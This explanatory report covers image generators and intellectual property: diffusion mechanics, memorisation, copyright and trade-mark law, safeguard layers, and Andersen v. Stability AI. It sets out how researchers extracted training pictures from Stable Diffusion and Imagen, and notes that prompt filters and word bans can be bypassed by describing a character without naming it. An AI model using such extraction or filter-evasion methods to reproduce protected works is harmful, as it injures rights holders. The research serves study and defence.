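# AI-generated images and intellectual property: copied works, counterfeit goods and the filters meant to stop them

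## How image generators work and which rights a picture can infringe

An image generator is a model that makes a picture from a written request, an uploaded picture or both. Well-known examples are Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and the image tools in ChatGPT. Developers train these models on huge collections of captioned pictures, gathered largely from the web, and many of the pictures belong to other people. The trained model can produce a near-copy of a training picture, a film studio's character, or a convincing photograph of a designer handbag that doesn't exist.

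Intellectual property means exclusive rights over creations and over the signs that businesses trade under. The rules on copying and counterfeiting are much older than image generators and fit them awkwardly. The work that one infringer used to do alone is now divided among a developer who trains the model, a user who asks for the picture and perhaps a seller who prints it. Any copying also passes through the model's parameters, which are numbers that nobody can read as a picture.

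A simple request illustrates most of the difficulties. A user names a famous cartoon character and asks for a product photograph of a white T-shirt with the character on the chest. The studio that owns the character sells its own shirts.

### From noise to a T-shirt

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Training runs the other way. The training software takes a finished picture, say a publicity drawing of the character, and buries it in noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, mixed the two like this:

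$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,e$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean picture, written as a list of pixel values, and $e$ is a list of the same length containing random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The step number $t$ sets how noisy the picture is, and $a_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as $t$ grows. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. With their settings, the picture is almost unchanged at step 1. By step 500, its multiplier is about 0.28 and the noise's is 0.96. At step 1,000, the picture's multiplier is about 0.006, which is far too small for anyone to make out the character.

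The model receives the noisy picture $x_t$, the step number and, in a text-to-image system, the caption. From these, it tries to predict the noise $e$. The software measures the squared difference between the predicted and real noise, then adjusts the weights (the numbers in the model that determine its output) to reduce this error slightly. It repeats this with different pictures, steps and noise.

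Learning to predict noise also teaches a model to draw, because the equation can be solved for $x_0$ once $x_t$ and $e$ are known. A good guess at the noise is therefore also a good guess at the picture underneath. When the noise is heavy and the caption names the character, a good guess depends on what the character looks like. Over many captioned examples, the model comes to associate the name with a face, a colour scheme and a way of standing. The procedure neither requires the model to keep any single drawing nor prevents it from doing so, and models do sometimes reproduce a particular training picture almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation.

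To make the T-shirt picture, the generator begins with pure noise. It predicts the noise, removes a small part of it, usually adds back a little fresh randomness, and repeats. Ho and colleagues observed that large features appear first and details last, so the outline of the shirt and the figure on it would settle well before the stitching. Different starting noise leads to a different shirt, so the same prompt can produce a copy of a known drawing on one run but not on the next.

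Later systems changed the engineering more than the principle. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved the process from pixels to a compressed version of the picture, which saves a great deal of computing. It also added the text through "cross-attention", layers that relate the words of the prompt to parts of the image. The compression typically shrinks each side of the picture 8 or 16 times, according to *iFSQ* (2026), a paper on the component that does the compressing. Many newer models also mix picture and noise in proportions $t$ and $1-t$, and predict the difference between the two.

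### Guidance

Left to itself, a diffusion model follows a prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they deleted the conditioning information (for a text-to-image model, the caption) at random from some of the examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a description and without one. At each step of generation they then combined the two predictions:

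$$\tilde{e} = (1+w)\,\hat{e}(x_t, c) - w\,\hat{e}(x_t)$$

The first term is the prediction with the prompt $c$, the second is the prediction without it, and $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. At $w = 0$ there is no guidance. At $w = 3$ the generator takes four times the first prediction and subtracts three times the second. This is the same as taking the prediction with the prompt and adding $w$ times whatever the prompt changed. For the T-shirt, the prompt mostly changed the shirt and the character, so guidance exaggerates both. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance gives clearer but less varied pictures. This suits a user who wants the character to be as recognisable as possible, but it also helps the studio's lawyers argue that the picture infringes.

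The same formula can steer a picture away from unwanted content if the operator replaces the empty prompt in the second term with a description of that content, known as a negative prompt. In *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025) studied negative prompts together with rewritten user prompts as a way to avoid generating copyrighted images. All three work for the reinsurer Munich Re, and they say this matters because reproduced training pictures can create legal liability for the user as well as the developer.

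### Generators that write pictures in tokens

Some current generators produce a picture as a sequence of image tokens, much as a chatbot produces text, rather than starting from noise. An encoder first compresses each training picture into a grid of tokens from a fixed list. If each side shrinks 16-fold, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32, or 1,024 tokens. The model learns to predict each token from the prompt and the tokens before it, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels. OpenAI has switched to this method. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts the company's older DALL·E, a diffusion model, with the token-by-token image generation in ChatGPT.

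Classifier-free guidance carries over to auto-regressive models almost unchanged. In *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain why these models need it. The model's scores for the next token strongly favour repeating earlier tokens, with or without a prompt, which leads to flat patches of colour. Subtracting one set of scores from the other cancels much of this shared bias and brings out the texture.

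The two designs can also be combined. GLM-Image, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, lays out a picture's content token by token and then uses a diffusion decoder to add the fine detail, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-Image uses "semantic tokens" to teach AI the difference*. Outsiders cannot always tell which design a model uses. OpenAI declined to say whether its Images 2.0 model used diffusion, tokens or a hybrid when it released the model, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). The design matters for safeguards because most technical protections come from work on diffusion models, and it is still unclear whether token-based models have the same weaknesses, as Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI*.

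### Copyright in the drawing and in the character

Copyright gives the author of an original work, or whoever now holds the rights, control over copying it, adapting it, distributing copies and displaying it in public. It protects the way an idea is expressed, such as the lines, colours and arrangement of a drawing, but not the idea itself. Anyone may draw a cheerful talking animal in short trousers, and a studio that owns such a character can object only if the drawing takes too much from it.

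Copyright does not protect style either. Asking for thick outlines and flat colours "in the manner of" the studio does not in itself take anything protected, although the output may still copy a particular work. Practice and terminology often go further than the law. In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI reported that it had added a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist, and called this a conservative approach. Shi and colleagues count style mimicry among the ways to infringe "data IP". This accurately reflects what artists complain about, but it is broader than copyright, and a safeguard that blocks a style may block something lawful.

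In the United States, a copyright owner must show that the defendant actually copied the work and that the two works have substantial similarity, meaning that one takes enough protected expression from the other to infringe. No fixed percentage determines how much is enough. The comparison leaves out anything the owner could not have protected, such as the shape of a T-shirt or the plain background of a product photograph. If the owner shows both copying and substantial similarity, the copier may still have a defence. The most important defence in these disputes is fair use, which permits some copying without a licence.

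The T-shirt picture will probably not match any one drawing, since the character may be in a pose that no animator ever drew. The studio still has a claim, because copyright can protect a distinctive character separately from the pictures and films in which it appears. The federal appeals court that covers California, home of the large studios, asks whether the character has physical as well as conceptual qualities, whether it stays recognisable from one appearance to the next, and whether it is especially distinctive. A famous cartoon character will usually pass this test, while a stock figure such as a grumpy wizard fails. A generator that has learned the character can therefore infringe without having memorised any picture.

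### Trade marks and counterfeits

A trade mark is a sign, such as a name or logo, that shows buyers which business is responsible for goods or services. Studios commonly register the names of their characters, and sometimes their images, as trade marks for clothing. Infringement usually depends on whether somebody has used the sign in trade in a way likely to mislead buyers about where the goods come from. It makes no difference whether the sign came from a training set. A picture that a fan makes and keeps at home does not infringe the trade mark, because it misleads no buyer. Unlike copyright, which expires, a trade mark can last as long as its owner keeps using and renewing it.

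Counterfeits are a narrower class, consisting of goods that carry a copy of a registered trade mark without its owner's permission. The T-shirt picture is not itself a counterfeit, because it is an image file rather than a physical product. But someone can use it to print or advertise a counterfeit shirt, or to advertise a shirt that does not exist.

The single request can touch all of these rights, depending on what happens before and after it:

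| What happens | Who does it | Right at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings of the character go into the training set | Developer | Copyright in each drawing |
| The generator returns the character in a new pose | User and operator, in shares the parties dispute | Copyright in the character |
| The generator returns a near-copy of one drawing | The same | Copyright in that drawing as well |
| The picture goes up on a public page | Whoever posts it | The copyright owner's control of display and distribution |
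| Shirts go on sale with the character's name on them | Seller | Copyright and trade mark; the shirts are counterfeits if they copy a registered mark |

### Who answers for the picture

United States law distinguishes direct infringement, which means copying, displaying or distributing a work oneself, from secondary liability, which is responsibility for someone else's infringement. A company can be secondarily liable if, for example, it induces the infringement, or if it profits from the infringement while having the right and ability to stop it.

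In the table's row with disputed shares, the operator and the studio disagree about who makes the copy. The operator would compare its generator to a photocopier: the user picks the character and presses the button, so the user makes the copy. The studio would compare it to an illustrator working to order, because the user supplied only a name and the operator's model drew every line on the operator's computers. Both comparisons have some merit, so a careful plaintiff pleads both direct and secondary liability. Disney and Universal did so when they sued Midjourney in June 2025, according to Radel-Cormann (2025), *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*. They accused the company of infringing directly and argued that, even if it blamed its subscribers, it was liable because it could control their prompts. One of their example prompts asked for Chewbacca in a "screenshot from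 movie".

A diffusion model does not look up stored files when it generates an image, although Radel-Cormann describes the generator as accessing stored data about Disney's works. Whether the model's weights still contain a copy in the legal sense is a separate and harder question.

Users can also be liable for copying they don't know about, because innocence is generally no defence to direct copyright infringement. Someone who asks for "a cute cartoon animal on a T-shirt" may receive a copyrighted character she has never seen. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), a paper on mathematical guarantees against unwitting copying, states that she has no feasible, general way to determine with confidence whether an output infringes.

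In United Kingdom law, secondary infringement means importing or dealing in an article that is an infringing copy made by someone else, while knowing or having reason to believe that it infringes. Despite the similar name, it differs from American secondary liability, which is one party's responsibility for another's act.

### Five points at which a safeguard can act

A safeguard can act on the training data, the weights, the prompt, the output, or the picture once it is in circulation. Shi and colleagues object to sorting safeguards by stage, because methods at the same stage can have different aims. For example, one training-time method suppresses memorisation, while another plants a watermark. They instead sort methods by the risk each one controls, which is probably better for comparing algorithms. But stage matters in a legal dispute, because somebody has to establish who could have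 prevented the picture and when.

Developers can remove duplicate images from the training data, since duplicates encourage memorisation, or leave out works whose owners have opted out. Artists can also use tools such as Glaze, which makes faint changes to a picture so that a model learns its style poorly. Filtering the training data works better for single pictures than for characters, because a famous character also appears in fan art, on lunch boxes and in the background of birthday photographs, and those images remain after the studio's own drawings are deleted.

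Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen character, object or style. The developer does not have to retrain the model completely, and people who download the model also get the change, whereas they do not get a filter that runs on the developer's server. Erasure may also worsen pictures of other subjects. For example, a model changed to stop producing one cartoon mouse may draw other mice less well.

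Prompt filters refuse or rewrite a request before the model generates a picture. They are inexpensive and require no changes to the model, but the unchanged model can still draw a character for anyone who describes it without naming it. Negative prompts also belong to this category, although they take effect while the picture is being generated.

An output filter checks the finished picture before the user sees it, so the wording of the request matters less. The filter can check whether the T-shirt picture exceeds a threshold of visual likeness, but it cannot determine whether the picture is substantially similar in law or whether the user has a licence from the studio.

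Once the picture is in circulation, the remaining options are to trace it and remove it. A provenance mark, which is signed data attached to the file or a hidden signal within the image, records how the picture was made. It can help a marketplace or a studio establish that the shirt in an advertisement came from a generator, but it does not show whether the picture infringes.

Operators combine these measures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes filtered training data, a check that can refuse a request before it reaches the image model, a second check on text and uploaded pictures, another on the finished image, and two kinds of provenance mark. OpenAI says it filters the data to improve quality and to reduce personal information and harmful material. The card does not mention leaving copyrighted characters out of the training data or erasing them from the model's weights.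 In such a system, the checks on the prompt and the output would have to stop a request for the T-shirt.

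## Experiments that recovered training pictures from image generators

The developers of the first large diffusion models saw little sign of copying. Google's Imagen team reported that overfitting was not an issue, and other researchers proposed using generated pictures to keep real ones, such as medical scans, private. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini et al. (2023) then recovered more than a hundred near-copies of training pictures from Imagen and Stable Diffusion.

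### How the extraction worked

Nasr and colleagues mainly targeted Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model with 890 million weights that was trained on 160 million captioned pictures. The training pictures were public, so the researchers could check any suspected copy. They worked as an ordinary user would, typing prompts and looking at outputs, except that they also knew the captions in the training data.

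The researchers first looked for pictures that occurred many times in the training set, because earlier work had found that models memorise duplicates far more often. Comparing 160 million pictures with one another pixel by pixel would have taken too long, so they used CLIP, a model that turned each picture into a list of 512 numbers and gave similar pictures similar lists. They counted pictures with closely matching lists as near-duplicates. They then used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures as prompts.

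For each prompt, the team generated 500 pictures from different starting noise, 175 million in all. Different noise normally produces a different picture, so a prompt that keeps returning the same one may be reproducing a training picture. The team flagged a prompt when at least 10 of its 500 outputs were nearly identical. Simply comparing pixels raised many false alarms, because unrelated pictures with large grey backgrounds have similar pixels, so the team cut each picture into 16 tiles and judged every pair by its worst-matching tile.

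Only then did they turn to the training pictures themselves, using this distance:

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are matching pixel values in the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $d$ is the number of values. The distance is 0 between identical pictures and 1 between a black picture and a white one. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG puts it about 0.02 away from the original. When the team typed only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", Stable Diffusion returned a portrait of her that was 0.031 away from one in the training set.

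The team set the limit at 0.15, and 94 of the recovered pictures fell within it. They also checked the 1,000 most suspicious outputs by eye and found another 13 near-copies, bringing the total to 107 (109 in the first version of the paper). Of the recovered pictures, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, 17% showed products for sale and 14% were logos or posters. About a third carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free reuse. Most of the rest had no notice of their own but may have been covered by the terms of the website that hosted them.

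### What the rate does and doesn't measure

The 107 recovered pictures came from 350,000 captions, a rate of 0.03%, or about one caption in 3,300. Measured against the 175 million outputs, the rate was one recovered picture per 1.6 million, but this counts each picture only once, however often it was generated. The team's rule required at least 10 matching outputs out of 500, so each try with a flagged caption had at least a 2% chance of producing a copy.

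These figures don't measure the risk for an ordinary user, which would have to be estimated from a sample of the prompts that people actually type. The team chose the captions most likely to cause copying and typed them exactly as they appeared in the training data, which few users would do, so the rate is higher than it would otherwise be. However, the team also used a strict definition of a copy, which lowers the rate. For example, a prompt for a photograph of Barack Obama produced a recognisable Obama, but the team didn't count it because the nearest training picture was more than 0.3 away. They would not have counted a cartoon character in a new pose either, and measuring that kind of copying takes a different test.

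The rate also applies only to Stable Diffusion. On Imagen, which had 2 billion weights, the team tried the 1,000 most duplicated captions and recovered 23 pictures, or 2.3%. They took this as proof that Imagen memorised much more. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the Stable Diffusion test included many pictures with fewer duplicates. However, a second test, on pictures unlike anything else in the training data, also suggested that Imagen memorised more. The team recovered 3 of the 500 most unusual pictures from Imagen, each of which occurred only once in its training data, but none of the 10,000 most unusual from Stable Diffusion. They attributed the difference to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller dataset.

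Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment on a current commercial generator because the last step requires the training pictures, which developers seldom release. Even in 2023, the team could not publish its Imagen matches because that model's training data was not public.

### Partial copies and similarity scores

Pixel distance misses a picture in which the generator copied one object and changed everything around it. Somepalli and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, went looking for these partial copies with a score called SSCD, short for self-supervised copy detection. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, much as CLIP does. Its training, however, teaches it to give a picture and an altered version of that picture (cropped or recoloured, say) nearly the same list, and to keep different pictures apart. The score for two lists $u$ and $v$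 is

$$s(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The team also tried a "split-product" version, which cuts both lists into chunks, compares each chunk with its counterpart and keeps the highest result. One copied region can then register even if the rest of the picture is new.

Somepalli and colleagues generated 9,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion from randomly chosen training captions. About 1.88% of them had a similarity score above 0.5 with a training picture. This is roughly sixty times the rate that Nasr and colleagues found, although the captions were not selected for having duplicated pictures in the training data. The rate is higher largely because the measure was looser. Somepalli and colleagues also searched only part of the training data, so they probably missed some copies.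 However, a score of 0.5 has no legal meaning, and two photographs of the same shoe on a white background may well exceed it.

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, coined the term "template verbatim" for a partial copy in which the generator returns a training picture largely intact but varies some of it, such as the colours. Webster also found memorised prompts with far less computing than the 175 million generations had taken. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), the method exploited what the model produces in a single denoising step.

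### What makes a model memorise

Most of the pictures recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. Even 100 copies make up only about one in a million training examples. The search targeted duplicates, so it was bound to find them, but the pattern was strong enough that Nasr and colleagues recommended removing near-duplicates from all training sets.

They tested deduplication on CIFAR-10, a standard research set of 50,000 tiny photographs. Sixteen small diffusion models, each trained on a random half of the set, generated about a million pictures in total and reproduced 1,280 training pictures. The team then deleted 5,275 near-duplicates, retrained the models and generated another million pictures. The retrained models reproduced 986 training pictures, 23% fewer. The team called this "not a substantial drop" but expected deduplication to help more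 with a large web collection, where duplicates had mattered more. Webster's results are a reason for caution, since newer systems trained on deduplicated data still produced template copies.

Captions matter as much as the pictures. Somepalli and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding Data Replication in Diffusion Models* that repeated pictures led to copying when their captions were repeated too. Repeating the picture alone made no difference in some tests and reduced copying in others. A likely reason is that the model learns to associate a picture with a caption that always accompanies it, but not with any particular phrase when the captions vary. A publicity still that hundreds of websites post with the same press-release caption would then be much more likely to be copied than one that fans describe in their own words.

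*Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) also supports this. Its method trains the model on noisy pictures so that it never learns the fine detail of a clean one. This alone hardly helped with text-to-image models, because their memorisation came mainly from the text. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) likewise traces the problem to the numerical form in which the model receives the prompt.

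Training for longer improves a model's pictures but also increases leakage. Nasr and colleagues tried to guess whether a given picture had been in a CIFAR-10 model's training set. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the pictures outside the set, they identified 7% of the training pictures early in training and close to 100% for the best models. Identifying a training picture is a much weaker kind of leak than reproducing it.

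### Spotting a memorised prompt

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found a way to catch copying before the picture exists. With a normal prompt, the starting noise has a large say in the layout and colours of the result. With a memorised prompt it has almost none, and every run ends at the same picture. The text must therefore be pushing unusually hard, and the generator already computes that push at each step. It is the difference between the noise prediction with the prompt and the prediction without it, which classifier-free guidance multiplies. Wen and colleagues averaged its size over the steps:

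$$D=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\hat{e}(x_t,c)-\hat{e}(x_t)\big\|$$

A high $D$ suggests memorisation. They tested this on 500 prompts that Webster had shown to be memorised by Stable Diffusion 1, and on 2,000 others that they assumed were not. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the other prompts, the test caught 76% of the memorised ones after a single denoising step of a single picture, in about 0.2 seconds. Ten steps raised this to 94%. The older method of generating 16 pictures and comparing them caught about 52% and took 40 seconds.

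These are excellent results for a laboratory test, but memorised prompts made up a fifth of the sample. If one prompt in 10,000 were memorised on a real service, then out of a million prompts the one-step test would catch 76 of the 100 memorised ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. That many false alarms would be tolerable if each one only made the generator try again with altered wording, but less so if the service refused the request. Template copies also tend to score lower than exact ones, so the test will miss some of them.

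Wen and colleagues also used $D$ to calculate how strongly each word in a prompt influenced the result. Changing the two most influential words usually stopped the model from reproducing the memorised picture, while even extensive changes to the other words did not. Some of the trigger words were trivial words or symbols that no human reader would have suspected, which helps to explain why crude word bans work poorly. Midjourney banned prompts containing "Afghan" to avoid pictures resembling the famous photograph of the Afghan girl, but the model still recreated it.

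Operators can also act on the alarm automatically. Wen and colleagues adjusted the numerical form of the prompt until $D$ fell, without changing the user's words. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) presents a more recent method, which steers the denoising away from the memorised picture and towards a different one that still fits the prompt. They report that it worked on two model architectures, against exact and template copies. All of these methods require access to the model's internal predictions, so a studio that sees only a website's outputs can't use them to check for copying.

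### Why most outputs are not copies

In theory, a diffusion model that learned its task perfectly could only return its training pictures. Suppose the training set holds three pictures and the model receives a slightly noisy version of one of them. The guess with the smallest average error is that picture, since neither of the others could plausibly have produced the input. A model that followed such guesses to the end would always return one of the three. The same reasoning holds for 160 million pictures. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, call it a paradox that diffusion models still produce new images, and they attribute the novelty to the model's errors. In a simplified two-dimensional version, errors in the denoising blurred the pull of individual training points and left a smooth path between them. They also found that with more training and larger models, predictions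 during generation moved relatively closer to the training pictures.

Timing seems to be a large part of the explanation. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) identified two points in training. The model begins to produce good pictures at the first point, which comes after the same number of steps whatever the size of the training set. It begins to memorise at the second point, which comes later in proportion to the number of pictures. Suppose a model draws well after 10,000 training steps and starts to memorise a set of 1,000 pictures after 50,000. With 10,000 pictures, it would still draw well after 10,000 steps but would not start to memorise until 500,000. If the developer stops training between the two points, the model produces new pictures even though it is capable of memorising. Above a certain training set size, which depends on the model,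 it never starts to memorise.

*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) also argues against the older view that only models too small to memorise can generalise. Even heavily oversized models generalised before they memorised, and the paper recommends stopping training early and matching its length to the size of the dataset.

This fits the extraction results rather well. A model trains 100 times as often on a picture that occurs 100 times as on one that occurs once, so it may already have passed the second moment for that picture but not for the rest of the set. But nobody has settled the theory. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, list limited capacity, the optimisation process and the architecture as rival explanations and say that it is unclear how these interact. Their experiments use CIFAR-10, and a studio can't use results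 about a whole dataset to determine whether a generator has memorised one particular poster.

### A guarantee in place of a search

Extraction experiments can prove that a model copies, but a failed search proves little. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, looked for a mathematical guarantee instead. They built on the rule that infringement requires actual copying, and therefore access to the work: an artist who has never seen a drawing and happens to produce its twin has not infringed. So they compared the real model with a "safe" one that never saw the work. A model is $k$-near access-free if, for every protected work $C$, every prompt $x$ and every output $y$,

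$$p(y\mid x)\;\le\;2^{k}\cdot \mathrm{safe}_C(y\mid x)$$

The model may produce any result at most $2^k$ times as often as a model that never saw the work. Suppose a model that never saw a certain drawing would produce something very like it once in a billion tries. With $k=10$, the real model may do so at most 1,024 times as often, or about once in a million tries. With $k=20$, the limit is about once in a thousand. With $k=30$, the multiplier exceeds a billion, so the guarantee no longer limits how often the model produces a near copy of the drawing.

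To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training set in two so that each protected work falls in only one half. They train a model on each half. For every possible output they take the smaller of the two probabilities, then scale the results up so that they add to 1. One of their examples has two protected drawings, each of which its own half-model returns half the time:

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller value | After scaling |
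|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawing B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both half-models copy constantly and the combination never does. It produces everything else twice as often as either half-model, so $k=1$.

Computing the smaller probability for every possible picture isn't practical with diffusion models, so in their image experiment Vyas and colleagues drew pictures from a model trained on all the data and rejected any that was too much more probable under that model than under either half-model. They treated two pictures as copyrighted and added enough copies of them to CIFAR-10 to make up about 2% of the training set. The ordinary model reproduced both. The filter rejected 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 surviving pictures copied either one.

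The guarantee behind this success was much weaker than the result, with $k$ at about 501. Vyas and colleagues reply that a safe model's chance of producing any particular CIFAR-10 picture exactly is about $2^{-7680}$, so even $2^{501}$ times that chance is negligible. This holds for pixel-perfect copies, but the calculation does not cover the vastly larger number of pictures similar enough to infringe.

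### Objections to near access-freeness

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, object that the test is both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because copyright lets later artists borrow ideas, facts, works whose term has expired, and sometimes protected expression, as in a parody. A model that must behave as though it had never seen a work can't borrow any of this from it. Letting the safe model for one work learn from that work doesn't solve the problem, because the output must also be likely under the safe models for all the other works. If those models don't draw on the first work, they will give a parody of it a low probability, and the parody will fail the test.

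Their example of leniency comes from a United States Supreme Court case. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith licensed her portrait of the musician Prince as a reference for one illustration by Andy Warhol, who made 16 works from it. A generator trained only on the Warhols could reproduce what was original in Goldsmith's photograph, even though it never had the photograph and so nominally had no access to her work.

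Vyas and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They suggest grouping related works so that they are removed from the training data together, and splitting the data into more parts when a work appears several times. They also say that their method does not address trade marks or fair use, and that whether courts would accept it is an open question. Grouping might work for the Prince portraits, but it would be a huge job for a famous character, with all its fan art.

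Aloni Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* shows, more damagingly, that a model can satisfy the definition and still copy word for word or pixel for pixel. A training method could also build an index from the idea of each work to the work itself. If a user then types an idea that nobody owns, such as the one behind a drawing, the half-model that has the drawing returns it with certainty, while the other would produce it once in a billion tries. Taking the smaller probability leaves one in a billion for the drawing and zero for everything else, so after scaling the drawing has a probability of 1. The model still satisfies the definition, with $k$ about 30 for this prompt, but the drawing is unprotected. Even a small fixed $k$ fails against a user who sends enough prompts, because each one can leak up to $k$ more bits of the training data. Nobody would build such an index by accident,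 and Cohen accepts that the method may still be useful in practice, but he objects to calling it a guarantee.

Cohen also reports a legal objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann. Copiers cannot defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied the same thing from somebody else, so comparing a model with a hypothetical safe one may not answer the question a court will ask.

His own proposal protects users instead of certifying models. It borrows from the "clean room" of reverse engineering, where a team works from a product's specification without ever seeing the product. A user counts as blameless if she would have copied with at most some tiny probability $\beta$ had the model never seen the work. The training method passes if her real chance of copying then stays below a chosen $\kappa$. Cohen proves that differential privacy can achieve this. Differentially private training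 adds noise so that no single picture can change the probability of any result by more than a factor of about $e^{\varepsilon}$. If the training set draws on $N$ protected works, and no two of its pictures share protected expression, then roughly

$$\kappa\approx e^{\varepsilon}N\beta$$

With $\varepsilon=5$ and a user whose $\beta$ is one in a billion, the risk is about 3% for 200,000 works and 0.15% for 10,000.

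Cohen agrees with Elkin-Koren and colleagues that copyright can't be reduced to privacy, and says that nobody had claimed it could. He wants conditions that are sufficient to prevent copying. He accepts that such conditions could be improved if they also block some lawful pictures, but considers conditions that let copies through useless.

These conditions are hard to meet, however. Cohen calls it "hopeless" to assemble a clean enough dataset for training a large general model, but thinks a clean set of tens of thousands of pictures is feasible, which is enough to adapt an existing model. When Nasr and colleagues applied differential privacy to their CIFAR-10 models, training failed every time, even with a very loose setting of $\varepsilon$ around 50. And no one, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen therefore proposes that when copying happens anyway, the provider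 should pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts can investigate.

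## Andersen v. Stability AI and whether training is fair use

Artists went to court over training shortly before the first extraction results came out. Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt on 13 January 2023, according to the docket in The Fashion Law's *Andersen, et al., v. Stability AI Ltd., et al*. The suit was the first copyright class action against image generator companies. Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion, Midjourney ran its own generator, and DeviantArt, a website where artists post their work, had added DreamUp, a tool built on Stable Diffusion.

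In their first complaint, the artists argued that Stable Diffusion held compressed copies of its training pictures, so every output was an adaptation of their work. But they conceded that an output was unlikely to closely match any particular training picture. In October 2023 William Orrick, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed nearly all of the claims, mostly with permission to try again, as recounted by Cleary Gottlieb (2023), the law firm that represented Midjourney. McKernan and Ortiz had not registered their copyrights, which American owners must do before suing, so Orrick dismissed their copyright claims with prejudice. MSK's *Federal Judge Dismissive of AI Complaint* explains that the surviving claim was that Stability AI had copied pictures to train the model.

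The artists came back with a longer complaint, seven more plaintiffs and a fourth defendant, Runway, which they said had helped to train Stable Diffusion. Orrick ruled on it on 12 August 2024 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024):

| Claim | Main defendants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying pictures to train a model | Stability AI, Runway, Midjourney | Continues |
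| The trained model is itself a copy or adaptation | Runway, Midjourney, DeviantArt | Continues |
| Inducing others to infringe by giving the model away | Stability AI, Runway | Continues |
| False endorsement and imitation of trade dress | Midjourney | Continues |
| Removing signatures and other copyright information | Stability AI, Runway, Midjourney | Dismissed for good |
| Unjust enrichment | All four | Dismissed, with leave to amend |
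| Breach of contract with its users | DeviantArt | Dismissed for good |

### Why the copyright claims survived

On a motion to dismiss, a judge takes the plaintiffs' facts as true and asks only whether they add up to a plausible claim. The training claim met that test most easily. LAION-5B, the dataset at issue, is a list of about five billion web links, not pictures, so anyone who trains on it must first download the pictures, which means copying them. Stability AI and Runway did not challenge this claim in 2024. Midjourney did, arguing that the artists should have to name the registered works it had used. Judge Orrick thought that was too much to ask of people who could not see inside a dataset of that size.

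The claim that the model itself infringes copyright could affect far more people. DeviantArt, which had not trained any model, warned that if merely using Stable Diffusion made it liable, so were the millions of others who had downloaded the model. The artists relied partly on a remark by Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. They also cited *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. DeviantArt answered that the study had found only 109 near-copies among 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures, which hardly suggested that the model could reproduce these artists' work. Orrick declined to weigh the study before the parties had exchanged evidence. He held only that storing a work as numbers does not defeat the claim,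 just as a film is still a film on videotape.

Mostaque's claim cannot be literally true. Two gigabytes divided among the 160 million pictures the extraction team counted is about 12 bytes each, enough to store a 12-letter word. A model could still store a few hundred pictures in detail and almost nothing of the rest, and the extraction results seem to fit that pattern. The artists will therefore have to show that the model memorised their own pictures, or persuade the court that something looser than memorisation counts as a copy.

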